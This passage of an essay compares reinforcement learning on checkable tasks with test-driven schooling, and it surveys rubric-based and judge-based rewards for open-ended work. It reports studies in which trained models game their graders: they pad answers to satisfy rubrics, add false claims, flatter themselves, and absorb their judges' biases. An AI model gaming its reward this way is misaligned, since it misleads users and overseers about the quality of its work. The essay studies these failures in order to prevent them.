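Developers have to divide a limited number of researchers and chips between skills that benchmarks measure and skills that benchmarks don't. This makes the developer a closer parallel to the school than the model is.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a possible example. In January 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had "screwed up" the model's writing, which users found harder to read than the older GPT-4.5's. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". If he is right, the writing suffered because staff were working on other things, and training on code need not have damaged it. But this is one executive's explanation, without figures, and both causes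 could have contributed.

Benchmarks also show which fields researchers focus on. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to American occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks were in management and 0.3% in legal work, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favor fields where instructions are simple to write and rewards are easy to verify. But many of these benchmarks come from universities, so they are an imperfect guide to how companies spend their money.

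Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks. Coding and mathematics tasks were the most common, and one founder said that developers concentrate on what is both valuable and "quantifiable". A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one company estimates that training on it uses about $2,400 of computing power. If a task's grader is unreliable, the developer can waste that computing power as well as the purchase price, which is a financial reason to prefer tasks that are easy to check.

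Developers may also neglect unmeasured qualities when they test models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. Evaluations of social impact were sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, developers said such disclosures got low priority unless they helped win customers or satisfy a legal requirement.

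A developer has more freedom than a school, though, because it can bring neglected work into training by building a new grader. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected rapid growth in training on office tasks such as filing expenses and making spreadsheets. Some thought training on mathematics might be shrinking, partly because it transfers less well to other abilities.

Budgets can also grow. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025. If a developer's budget doubles while the share for open-ended work falls from 40% to 25%, open-ended work still gets 25% more money than before. Models' performance on open-ended work would fall further behind their performance in mathematics, but it could still improve, much as science scores rose in the Indian schools where teachers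 began to teach more.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Under No Child Left Behind (NCLB), a school's rating depended on how many pupils passed, so it improved when a school lifted a pupil just over the pass mark but not when it helped one who would fail or pass anyway. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach found a matching pattern in Chicago fifth-graders' scores. After the city's 1996 reforms, and again after NCLB, pupils in the middle of the distribution improved in math and reading. At least the bottom 20% showed little sign of improvement, and their math scores may have been lower than expected.

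Jennings and Sohn (2014), in *Measure for Measure*, found that teachers in a large urban district also concentrated on pupils close to passing, and that they emphasized test-specific skills with those pupils. Weaker pupils gained more when the standard was easy, and stronger pupils when it was difficult. This may explain why Jacob found gains in reading even among Chicago's weakest pupils. Jennings and Sohn also found that accountability changed the inequality between pupils on the official test but not on low-stakes tests of similar skills.

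RLVR has a similar blind spot, because GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts in a group pass or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance that the group is useful is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
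| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time is useful about 13 times as often as one it solves 1% of the time. Developers reinforce this difference by leaving out tasks that are too hard or too easy. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

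The results for models partly resemble those from Chicago. When Nguyen, La and colleagues tested their three models on four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy in all 12 comparisons. But when the models had many attempts at each problem, the share of problems solved at least once fell in 10 of the 12. The problems that became harder were mostly ones the models had been unlikely to solve before GRPO. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, where a Llama model fell from 48% to 25%, although lucky guesses may have inflated the original score.

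The researchers then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's responses. When the model was allowed many attempts at each problem, the method beat ordinary GRPO in all 12 comparisons, and first-attempt accuracy was about the same. A school could similarly give its extra lessons to the pupils furthest behind, but it would have to take the time from other pupils.

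Chicago's weakest pupils mostly failed to improve, while a model can lose solutions it once had because it uses the same weights for every problem. But a problem that is too hard today may become learnable after the model trains on easier ones, and more attempts can produce rare successes to train on. The parallel applies only to tasks with a checker. A wedding speech has no pass mark, so the formula can't predict how its quality will change.

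### What the school record predicts

In schools that put pressure on math and reading, scores in science and social studies also rose, but some of the gains in math and reading disappeared on unfamiliar questions. If models follow this pattern, RLVR on final answers should harm a model's mathematical explanations before it harms its advice. To test this, blind graders could compare explanations and advice from before and after training, and record how often they prefer the trained model's version of each. The prediction is wrong if the advice gets worse but the explanations do not.

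Reading probably helped pupils learn science. If the same is true of models, training on mathematics should improve skills that depend on mathematics more than skills that don't. For example, a model should improve more at estimating the cost of a project than at writing a eulogy. The prediction is wrong if a model's gains are unrelated to how much each task depends on mathematics. The evidence so far is divided. The results of Hu and colleagues for programming, law and medicine fit the prediction, but the model that Huan and colleagues trained improved most on questions about a conversation.

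Gains from RLVR should also be smaller on an audit test, which covers the same mathematics as the usual test but in an unfamiliar format, such as asking which step in a solution is wrong. Researchers could give a model both tests before and after RLVR and compare the gains, adjusting for any difference in difficulty. If the gains are equal, there is no sign of score inflation.

If Jennings and Sohn's finding about pass marks carries over to models, a model should improve more on problems it initially solves 20% to 80% of the time than on those it solves 1% of the time. That advantage should be smaller on reworded versions of the problems that require the same mathematics.

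The school record and the evidence on suppression lead to different predictions about repair. A pupil who missed a year of science needs many new lessons, but a model whose advice has got worse should recover after a few updates on examples that show the form of good advice and contain little of its substance. If recovery takes as much training as teaching the skill originally did, RLVR has done more than suppress it.

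## Can open-ended work be scored without repeating the problem?

Training on checkable tasks can repair some of its own side effects if developers add unanswerable problems, reward calibrated confidence or informative reasoning, or mix personas into mathematics problems. But these methods don't measure whether advice is good. Developers need a grader for the advice itself, and the model may then learn to raise its score without giving better advice.

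### A rubric for one request

One approach is to turn "good advice" into a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

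$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. In one version, the weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

Suppose a woman writes: "My father has dementia and got lost twice this month. I'm 52, I like my job, and my brother lives nearby. Should I quit to look after him?" Here are three possible answers.

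The blunt answer tells her to quit because family comes first. The thoughtful answer suggests three months' leave, with her brother covering two days a week, because she can return from leave but, at 52, might not find another job as good. It adds that someone who had promised a parent care at home might reasonably resign, and that others would choose a care home. The fluent answer recommends nothing. It calls this a deeply personal decision, then gives one sentence each to safety, family support, flexible hours, professional care, differing values, retirement savings and self-care.

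| Criterion | Weight | Blunt | Thoughtful | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers her father's safety and her brother's help | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions at least two alternatives to quitting | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says why people might choose differently | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions her savings or pension | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Expresses sympathy | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
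| Avoids false claims about benefits or the law | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.21** | **0.77** | **1.00** |

The blunt answer scores low on the rubric, but the fluent one gets full marks. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the advantages would be −1.36 for the blunt answer, +0.33 for the thoughtful one and +1.03 for the fluent one, so training would reinforce the fluent answer about three times as strongly as the thoughtful one.

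The developer could add an essential criterion, "recommends a next step based on her situation". The thoughtful and fluent answers would then tie at 0.81. The fluent answer could score higher again by ending with "Since your brother lives nearby, start by talking to him".

### What rubrics have achieved

Gunjal and colleagues used this kind of reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on ratings the judge gave without a rubric.

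In a further experiment, training on a judge's unaided ratings gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used a rubric written with the help of one. A reference answer without a rubric was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the improvement. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" worked worse than criteria written for each prompt.

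GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may reflect its biases as a judge. On a multiple-choice science test, where those biases matter much less, the relative gain was up to 7%. Many of the questions were also close to checkable. For example, one sample rubric requires a sodium bicarbonate dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. The results are therefore better evidence about technical questions than about the woman's question.

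### Scoring whole responses

A developer can instead score responses with a reward model trained on people's preferences. Bhaskar and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before responding to real users' requests, and the reward model scored only the responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way scored 50.4 on WildBench, compared with 42.0 for a version trained with the same reward model but without reasoning first.

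They also trained copies of another Llama model on mathematics with a checker, on chat with the reward model, or on both. Each run lasted 120 steps.

| Training after fine-tuning | MATH-500 (competition problems) | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics barely changed the chat scores. In this short run, chat fell behind because nothing rewarded it, not because training on mathematics damaged it. The combined run kept most of the gains in mathematics and on WildBench but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval, perhaps because chat received only half of the updates.

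Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring one. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge for creative writing. It reads two responses, writes principles for judging them, criticizes both, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Training rewarded it for giving the higher score to the response that the preference data marked as better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the judge's initial examples, but it favored whichever response came first about 60% of the time, so the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders.

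Jia and colleagues then used the judge to train a writing model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Each response gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise. The researchers report that the model improved steadily and was less prone to reward hacking than one trained with a conventional reward model.

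By comparing responses, a judge can still rank them when they all meet every criterion on a checklist. But comparison also sets no limit beyond which more of a trait stops being rewarded. If the judge likes ornate prose, the more ornate of two responses wins, however ornate both already are.

### Turning open questions into multiple choice

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) did most of the training without a judge. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and put the two responses in random order. The model reasoned about which was better and answered A or B, and a program checked the letter.

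After this training, a distilled 14-billion-parameter model averaged 40.8 on seven tests of chat, writing and instruction following, compared with 37.5 after training with a reward model. When both methods used the same source of prompts, the advantage fell from 3.3 points to 1.75. For a model without built-in reasoning, the advantage was 0.5 points.

Training a model to choose between essays can apparently help it write them, but it also creates an answer key for questions that may have no single right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, and the key records one person's choice. A model that always picks A is right 60% of the time, while a model that picks A 60% of the time, to match the split, is right only 52% of the time. The reward therefore favors always picking the majority's choice, and the model cannot answer that the choice depends on the reader.

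Zhang and colleagues may have made this worse by dropping questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. The remaining pairs probably include a larger share on which people disagree or the label is wrong.

They also found that the model's responses became very short when it trained only on multiple-choice questions. They measured this on the training questions, which need only a letter as an answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model would respond to ordinary requests. To prevent the shortening, they added a lightly weighted preference reward on a small set of open-ended prompts, so the final method still depends partly on a reward model.

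None of the seven tests measures whether the model became more inclined to give one answer on contested questions. A direct test would compare the model's predictions, before and after training, on the posts where Ni and colleagues' annotators disagreed. If the model did become more one-sided, the developer could ask it to predict what share of people would choose a given answer, and reward it for accuracy.

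### What the list leaves out

These rewards are all still substitutes for quality, and a model can neglect whatever they omit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this even with a judge that applied its rubrics well. They trained a model on medical rubrics, then had three leading AI models compare its responses with those of the original model. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them.

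When rated on seven-point scales without the rubrics, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its responses grew longer and contained more false claims. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

That comparison involved no people and used one training run for each setup. AI judges often favor detail. *BiasScope* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 judge preferred longer explanations even when they added nothing. Judges without a rubric nevertheless preferred the shorter original responses, which is surprising given this bias.

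Good pitfalls are hard to write, which limits the obvious remedy of adding more of them to the rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfalls, the HealthBench score did not change, perhaps because AI-written pitfalls were too vague to catch real mistakes. One of their sample pitfalls is that a response "does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood chemistry too quickly. They give pitfalls a positive weight, assuming that each one describes the good behavior, so a judge that applied this one literally would reward a response for leaving out the risks. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in rubrics before training.

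Preference rewards also have gaps, sometimes in skills a program could easily check. In an experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72.3 to 57.1 on IF-Eval during reinforcement learning. They suspect the reward model cannot reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward model for writing quality with a separate model that checks constraints such as word limits. A response that breaks a constraint always gets a negative advantage, which means training discourages it, however well written it is. Scores on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, rose from 83.4% to 86.7%, and human experts preferred the method's responses in 72.75% of comparisons.

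A model can also pick up its judge's opinions. Suppose a judge rates advice to keep a job 0.1 points higher than equally well-argued advice to quit, and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.05$. At the optimum, the ratio of advice to stay to advice to quit rises by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. A model that used to recommend each equally often would recommend keeping the job 88% of the time, even though the judge's preference could be too small to notice in any single rating.

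Bhaskar and colleagues tested how quickly a model learns a preference built into its reward by adding a bonus for the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of responses from the model that reasoned before answering and 19% from the one that did not. By step 100, both were at about 95%. With the ordinary reward model, both began to praise their own answers more often. These experiments did not measure whether the models' moral or political opinions changed.

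### Changing the criteria

If a model learns to exploit a fixed list of criteria, the developer can keep changing the list. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) begin with one criterion for fiction, such as plot coherence, and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs.

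They chose 100 steps based on runs that each trained a model on a single criterion. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With the changing list, a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

That human result shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that changing the criteria was the reason, because the annotators saw no stories from a model trained on a fixed list. An AI judge did compare the two approaches and preferred the changing list 71.4% of the time. Much of the benefit came from judging responses in pairs. On one fiction test, the win rate against the original model was 73.9% for the full method, 69.6% for pairwise judging with a fixed list, and 55.7% for changing criteria without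 pairwise judging. On health questions, where the criteria are easier to check, changing the list mattered more.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On science questions, a model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5% and had lost 21.5 points by step 600, while its training reward stayed high. A model trained with half the criteria left out at each step lost 16.4 points, so dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Both models reached similar peaks at around step 200, so a developer who stopped training there would have gained almost as much with the full rubric.

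### Better judges and human checks

To know when to stop training, a developer needs a second judge that isn't used for training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the medical criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to its training judge. When the training judge was weak, the share of these criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When it was strong, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger judge helps, but it costs more. Yang and colleagues used one only for periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much per word as their training judge.

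Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of cases independently, a majority vote errs on only 2.8%. If they all mistake length for quality, the vote is no better than one judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges have different preferences, which is encouraging. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with most people in 39.4% of comparisons designed to expose common biases. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

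Human spot checks can catch errors that AI judges share, if the sample is large enough. In a blind test by Bhaskar and colleagues, the model that reasoned first won 62% of comparisons with the one that did not, but the test used 50 prompts, so chance could explain the result. A developer would need about 200 comparisons to have a good chance of noticing that people prefer the trained model only 40% of the time. The human judges should also work without the rubric, because using one can make them miss the losses the check is meant to find.

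### Broader measures in schools

Vermont tried something similar in the early 1990s, when it began to assess fourth- and eighth-graders on portfolios of their writing and math work. Teachers told RAND researchers that they now spent more class time on problem solving, which was one of the aims. But the portfolios took a lot of teachers' time, and in 1992 two teachers' scores for the same work often differed widely. Agreement improved the following year, more in math than in writing.

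An AI judge would probably be more consistent than Vermont's teachers, but a model in training can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time. When graders make different mistakes, many of those mistakes average out.

Performance assessments, which ask pupils to write or carry out a task, also cost more than multiple choice. In 2003, the US General Accounting Office estimated that states would spend $1.9 billion through 2008 on the tests required by No Child Left Behind if they used only multiple choice, and $5.3 billion if they included some written answers. Kentucky's written tests showed that the extra money doesn't guarantee trustworthy scores.

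The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, required states to add at least one other indicator of school quality or student success. Most states chose chronic absence, which schools could calculate from attendance records they already kept. This gave schools a reason to care about something besides test scores, but not about traits that are harder to measure, such as curiosity. Chronic absence then nearly doubled during the pandemic, so it is hard to tell whether counting it improved attendance.
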